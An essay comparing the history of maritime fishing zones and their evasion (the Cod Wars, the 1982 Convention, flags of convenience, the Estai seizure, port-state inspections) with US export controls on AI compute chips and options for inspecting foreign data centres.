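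The other proclamation, Truman's *Proclamation 2668* (1945), asserted a right to create fish conservation zones off the US coast. The United States would regulate its own fishermen there, but would regulate foreigners who already fished there only by agreement with their governments. Truman conceded the same right to any other state that recognised American fishing interests off its shores, and he did not restrict navigation. His officials had consulted twelve governments beforehand. Sun finds that the proclamations drew no widespread protest.

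In 1947, Chile and Peru went further and claimed sovereignty over the sea itself out to 200 miles, while still allowing foreign ships to sail through. The seabed off their coasts drops away steeply, so a claim to the continental shelf would have gained them little. Ecuador joined them in the Santiago Declaration of 1952.

Peru soon enforced the claim. In November 1954 it captured several ships from the whaling fleet of the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis and fined him $3 million, which his insurers paid. Ecuador and Peru also seized many American tuna boats over the next two decades. Under a US law of 1954, the Treasury repaid the owners' fines, so a Californian captain had much less reason to buy a fishing licence from Ecuador.

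States tried to agree on maritime limits at United Nations conferences in 1958 and 1960. They accepted coastal states' rights over the continental shelf but couldn't agree on fishing limits. In 1960 the United States and Canada proposed a six-mile territorial sea with a further six-mile fishing zone. The proposal fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

### The Cod Wars and two reversals

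Iceland, which earned most of its export income from fish, extended its fishing limit to 12 miles in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. British trawlers had fished there for generations and kept coming each time under Royal Navy protection. Newspapers called the confrontations the Cod Wars. Iceland had no navy, only a few coastguard ships. From 1972 these ships towed a device behind the trawlers to cut the steel cables that held their nets.

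The International Court of Justice ruled in 1974 that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British boats from its 50-mile zone. The court accepted that Iceland had preferential fishing rights because the country depended heavily on its coastal fisheries, but it declined to rule on whether such zones were lawful in general. Iceland had refused to take part in the case, and a year later it claimed a 200-mile zone.

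Britain gave in anyway. Icelandic politicians had threatened to close the NATO base at Keflavik, from which American aircraft tracked Soviet submarines, and in February 1976 Iceland broke off diplomatic relations with Britain. In June the British government accepted Iceland's 200-mile fishing zone in return for six more months of fishing by about 24 trawlers a day. In January 1977 Britain introduced its own 200-mile fishing limit.

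Canada used the same approach for pollution. After the American oil tanker *Manhattan* sailed through the Northwest Passage in 1969, Canada passed a law in 1970 that set pollution rules for ships up to 100 miles from its Arctic coast. It also refused to accept the International Court's jurisdiction over disputes about the law, which suggests its lawyers expected to lose. The United States protested. In 1982, the Convention on the Law of the Sea included an article that lets coastal states make special pollution rules for ice-covered waters in their EEZs.

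The United States had opposed 200-mile claims for nearly three decades, partly for the sake of its navy and tuna fleet. But fishermen in New England and Alaska were losing their catch to Soviet and Japanese factory ships. In 1976 Congress claimed control of fishing within 200 miles of the US coast, starting in March 1977. It left out tuna so that the United States could go on denying that Ecuador had any right to regulate tuna fishing off its coast.

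British and American lawyers changed their position on the sea because their governments, which had both coasts and distant fleets, came to value the coasts more, not because the lawyers had discovered a better theory. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a similar pattern in cyberspace, where governments weigh protection from foreign intrusions against freedom to run their own operations abroad, and argue accordingly.

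### The bargain of 1982

Developing countries did much to turn these separate claims into a general rule. In a 1972 paper, Kenya proposed an "exclusive economic zone" in which a coastal state would control economic activity out to 200 miles. The state would not own the sea there, so other states could still sail through it, fly over it and lay cables. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted this division of rights.

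The Convention lets a coastal state board, inspect and arrest foreign fishing vessels in its zone, but the state must promptly release the ship and crew once the owner posts a reasonable bond. It may not imprison anyone for illegal fishing unless the governments concerned have agreed to allow it. If it does not release the ship, the flag state can take the case to an international tribunal.

Coastal states also have only limited powers in their EEZs. Guinea arrested the tanker *Saiga* in 1997 after it had sold fuel to fishing boats in Guinea's EEZ. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a coastal state cannot apply its general customs law there to protect its revenue.

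The negotiators treated the Convention as one package. Naval powers accepted the new zones along with guaranteed passage through international straits. Landlocked countries, which had resisted the zones because they could not claim any, received a right to share in the fish that their coastal neighbours did not catch. By July 2024 the Convention had 170 parties, and 140 states had claimed an EEZ.

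The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, though it claims an exclusive economic zone and treats most of the Convention's rules as customary law. In December 2023 it announced the outer limits of its continental shelf under the modern legal definition (Baumert, *The Continental Shelf Beyond 200 Nautical Miles*, 2024). It has also continued to act unilaterally. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. *From Mare Liberum to Make America Great Again* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) interprets the order as a return to treating the high seas as open to appropriation.

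### How fleets got round the zones

Owners of distant-water fleets suddenly had far fewer places to use their expensive ships. Some turned to a *flag of convenience*, a registration in a country with little oversight. Beyond 200 miles, regional organisations set fishing quotas that applied only to their member states. An owner from a member state could avoid the quota by moving his ship to the register of Belize or Honduras, which took little more than paperwork and a fee.

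Inside the zones, foreign fleet owners could qualify their boats for local licences by setting up joint ventures with local businessmen, who supplied a name and an address. Many coastal states welcomed these ventures because they brought ships, jobs and fees, but the local partner sometimes owned the business only on paper.

In the 1980s, companies with mostly Spanish owners registered fishing boats in Britain and caught fish that counted against British quotas. A 1988 law tried to stop this by requiring that British citizens living in Britain own at least 75% of any company that registered a fishing boat. The owners of 95 boats sued in what became the *Factortame* case, and in 1991 the European Court of Justice ruled that the nationality condition broke European law. The British test was stricter than the 50% threshold in the US Affiliates Rule, but a treaty Britain had signed prevented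 it from applying the test to other Europeans.

A fleet could also avoid inspectors by unloading at sea. A refrigerated carrier would collect catches from several fishing boats and mix them. By the time it reached port, nobody could easily tell which fish came from which boat, and the boats could stay out for months. Boats that obey the rules also use these transfers to save fuel, so a ban would penalise them.

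Some crews fished just outside the EEZ. Fish swim across the boundary, so these boats could legally deplete a stock that the coastal state was trying to protect inside it. In the central Bering Sea, a patch of high seas surrounded by the American and Russian zones, foreign fleets caught over 1.4 million tonnes of pollock in 1989. The stock then collapsed, and in 1992 they caught about 10,000 tonnes. Similarly, a customer can lawfully rent 700 H100s at a site where the US limit is about 758, because a clear limit lets people see exactly how much they can do without breaking the rule.

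### The *Estai* and the agreements that followed

Canada had a problem of this kind off Newfoundland, where parts of the rich Grand Banks lie outside the 200-mile limit. Its governments also made poor use of their power to protect the cod inside that limit. After claiming the zone in 1977, Canada built up its own fleet and set quotas too high. In 1992 it had to close the cod fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work.

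Meanwhile, Spanish boats were fishing for turbot just outside the line. The regional organisation had allotted the European Union 3,400 tonnes for 1995, but the EU used its right to object and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. On 9 March, about 245 miles from the coast, Canadian officers fired warning shots and seized the Spanish trawler *Estai*. They reported finding a net with illegally small mesh and a hidden hold full of undersized fish.

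The EU called this piracy, and Canada had almost certainly exceeded its powers under the law of the time. No court decided the question, because Canada had again withdrawn such disputes from the International Court's jurisdiction in advance. The two sides settled in April. Canada dropped the case and stopped applying its law to Spanish boats, the EU got a larger share of the turbot than its original quota, and both agreed to put an independent observer on every vessel.

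That August, a United Nations conference adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement, which it had been negotiating since 1993. The Agreement lets inspectors from one party board another party's fishing boats on the high seas in areas that a regional organisation manages. If they find signs of a serious violation, they tell the flag state, which has three working days to investigate the case itself or let the inspecting state do so. If it does neither, the inspectors can order the boat into port. The Agreement therefore gave states like Canada a lawful way to do much of what Canada had done by force. But it binds only states that join. China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet, signed in 1996 but did not ratify it for decades.

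Port inspections can reach boats whose flag states have joined no fisheries agreements, because a catch is worth nothing until it is landed and a government can search ships in its own ports without anyone's permission. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, adopted in 2009 and in force since 2016, a foreign fishing vessel must request entry to a port and declare what it is carrying. If there is sufficient proof of illegal fishing, the port state must refuse entry or admit the vessel only for inspection. The agreement also covers refrigerated carriers, which makes it harder to avoid inspection by transferring fish at sea. Captains then look for ports whose governments have not joined the agreement or don't check ships.

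These measures narrowed the gaps but did not close them. The fisheries scientist David Agnew and colleagues estimated in 2009 that illegal and unreported fishing took between 11 and 26 million tonnes a year, compared with a reported marine catch of around 80 million. Their estimate predates the port agreement, and nobody appears to have measured convincingly how much has changed since. Governments kept the EEZ despite such losses, and a chip control that some buyers evade could likewise be worth having.

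### Fish and chips side by side

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between maritime zones and controls on AI compute. The nearest attempt is a 2023 essay on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, which suggests that the history of ocean governance is a better guide to AI than the history of nuclear weapons. It discusses data and language models in general and proposes no zones. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) draws its lessons from a related subject, the fight of oil-producing countries for control of their own oil.

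| | Maritime zone | Control on AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| What the state claims | Fish, oil and other resources off its own coast | A say over who gets or uses certain chips, in any country |
| Who gains | Its fishing fleet and treasury, and sometimes the fish | Its security services, while its chipmakers lose sales |
| Who can inspect | Its own officers, at sea | Local officers, or its own with permission |
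| How people get round it | New flags, local partners, transfers at sea, fishing just outside | False end users, local partners, resale, staying under the threshold |
| What other states get | Zones of their own and free navigation | Chips, if they and their companies cooperate |

Maritime zones and compute controls seem most alike in how people evade them. A foreign company can use a local one as a front, and middlemen can mix or relabel goods before an inspector sees them. The ownership tests in *Factortame* and the Affiliates Rule also share the same difficulty, because they work only if officials can identify the owners and no treaty or trade deal blocks the tests.

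Reflagging is harder with chips than with boats. A boat's owner can escape a quota by changing its registration, but the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to the chip itself. The investor karimalmansour argues in *The Global Compute Cartel* that a chip designer could move its headquarters to Singapore or Zurich without freeing its products from US law. Customers have more room to escape the controls by moving, because whether the US bars a company depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

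Chip controls also have less support from domestic industry than fishing limits did. Icelandic fishermen gained from every extension of the limit and had good reason to report foreign trawlers. NVIDIA loses a customer whenever BIS bars one, and a reseller earns money by not asking who the buyer is. A coastal state's fishing industry therefore tends to help with enforcement and demand more of it, while chip companies have lobbied for looser rules. American AI developers benefit when their Chinese rivals lack chips, but few are in a position to see a suspicious shipment.

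### Boarding a ship and entering a data centre

An EEZ is no state's territory, so no foreign police force had authority over the Icelandic officers who cut a British net there. A data centre in Johor is on Malaysian soil, where American officers are not free to act in this way. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim over a data centre does not by itself give a government control of it.

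The difficulty is greatest inside China, and Tang and Tran doubt that BIS could enforce its licence conditions there. The nearest maritime equivalent would be a coastal state trying to inspect fish in freezers in the country that sent the fleet.

A coastal state can board a ship almost at will, but it can only fine the owner and must release the ship on bond. The United States can seek long prison sentences and cut a company off from American technology without a hearing, but it cannot enter a data center abroad to inspect it. Heavier penalties make up for some of the missing inspections, but only for people who have something to lose and think they may be caught.

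Port inspections are a better model for chip controls than patrols at sea, because they take place where the goods have to appear and the inspecting state has full authority. The obvious equivalent for chips is the factory, or the US testing laboratory that H200s must pass through on their way to China. But chips leave the factory before anyone has misused them, whereas fish reach port after the offence, when an inspector can compare the catch with the boat's logbook and track. A later check on chips would have to be tied to something the operator keeps coming back for, such as repairs, software updates or the next generation of chips.

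### Who else can make the claim?

Truman could offer other countries the right he was claiming because most of them had a coast. That offer did more than any legal argument to spread the 200-mile zone. A government that objected to its neighbour's zone could claim one itself, which gave it a reason to defend the rule. Britain claimed its own within months of losing its dispute with Iceland over Iceland's zone.

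Washington has nothing comparable to offer Malaysia. It could concede that every country may control the advanced AI chips made with its own technology, but Malaysia has no such technology on which the rest of the world depends. Only a few governments could use that right, mainly those of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can do something similar with rare earths, and Washington disliked being subject to the rules China issued in October 2025.

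Most countries are therefore in the position of the landlocked states at the law of the sea conference. They bear the burden of someone else's claim and cannot make one of their own. The landlocked states got a share of the surplus catch, and a host state could reasonably ask for a dependable supply of chips in return for inspections. The AI Diffusion Rule offered a version of this by doubling the quota of governments that gave certain assurances, but the United States dropped the scheme after four months, before it had properly begun, which made it a poor substitute for a treaty commitment.

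Host states have a claim of their own, since every data centre needs land and electricity. Malaysia cannot stop American companies from getting chips, but it can decide whether they use the chips in Johor. That gives Malaysia some bargaining power, though much less than a coastal state has over a fishing fleet, because the companies can look for another host.

### What moves and what stays

Iceland could watch its cod grounds with a few patrol boats because the fish crossed boundaries but the grounds did not move, and any fleet that wanted Icelandic cod had to go there. By contrast, a developer that loses access to chips in Johor can rent them in Brazil or Germany and notice little difference apart from some network delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects such a shift if Congress restricts only foreign data centres, because Chinese companies could rent from data centres in the United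 States instead.

Computing work is easier to move than a fishing ground, but the difference is smaller for the largest training runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs a great deal of power and takes months to build, while work that runs on a few hundred chips can move within a day. Maritime zones are therefore a better precedent for controls on large clusters than for controls on every rented server.

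Computing could also move to sea. *Computing at Sea* (2026) says that coastal states' jurisdiction over floating and underwater data centres in the waters of their EEZs is legally untested in most places. The Convention gives a coastal state jurisdiction over artificial islands and many fixed installations in its zone, so a platform anchored off Johor would probably come under Malaysian rules. A ship full of servers that keeps moving is a harder case. Under the Convention, states must settle disputes over uses it does not assign to either side "on the basis of equity", which leaves the outcome almost entirely open. The EAR would still apply to the chips on board, but on the high seas American officers would normally need the flag state's consent to inspect them.

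Chip controls also leave less time to reach an agreement than maritime claims did. Chile made its claim in 1947 and the Convention followed 35 years later, when fish and oil were just as valuable. Thirty-five years from the first US chip rules of October 2022 is 2057. By then, today's chips will be obsolete and other countries may well be making comparable ones. A controlling state therefore has to reach an agreement while its suppliers are still hard to replace.

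### Graded rights online

Maritime law can also serve as a model for designing other legal rules, whatever its value as a precedent. In *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty*, Krishnamurthy (2025) proposes that states have limited, graded rights in cyberspace, as they do offshore, instead of full sovereignty over everything that passes through their territory. His subject is the internet and its freedom, and he does not discuss chip controls.

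He starts from *baselines*, the lines along a coast from which states measure their maritime zones. A state has full sovereignty over everything on the landward side. Online, it could likewise keep full control of an "internal cyberspace", such as military networks and the systems that run its power grid, and shut foreigners out. Its rights would weaken by degrees beyond that line. A foreigner who connects to an ordinary server in the country would have something like a ship's right of innocent passage through coastal waters, which lasts as long as the visitor does not harm the state's peace, good order or security. Traffic that only crosses the country between two points outside it would have still more freedom, as ships do in an EEZ.

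Rights could also differ by layer. In the Bay of Bengal, international tribunals gave Bangladesh rights over some areas of seabed where India or Myanmar has rights over the fish in the water above. Krishnamurthy suggests dividing rights over the internet's technical layers in the same way. A state might have full sovereignty over the cables and machines on its soil, but only limited rights over the movement of data between devices.

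One objection to comparing the internet to the sea is that the internet consists of equipment on land, where states are already sovereign. Krishnamurthy answers that the law treats the sea as a separate place even though ships are also built on land and nearly every voyage starts and ends there. The comparison works fairly well for messages that cross a dozen countries in a second, but less well for training a model, which happens in one building, draws power from one grid and can continue for months.

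Applied to AI compute, Krishnamurthy's scheme would give the United States very little. The data centre in Johor would be on the landward side of Malaysia's baseline, under Malaysian sovereignty. A customer in Shanghai might gain a right to use it unless Malaysia could show that the use was harmful. BIS wants nearly the opposite. The scheme leads to this result because Krishnamurthy aims to stop governments from dividing up the internet.

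His idea of layers is more useful. Malaysia could keep full authority over the building while granting the state that supplied the chips a narrow right, such as checking twice a year whether the chips are still there and who is renting them. Limits modeled on those of the EEZ could make this right tolerable. Inspectors could look for diverted chips but not use the visit to enforce other American laws, just as Guinea could not use its zone to collect customs duties. A suspected operator could post a bond and keep running while an independent tribunal heard the case quickly. Foreign governments currently cannot take the case of a company on the Entity List to such a tribunal.
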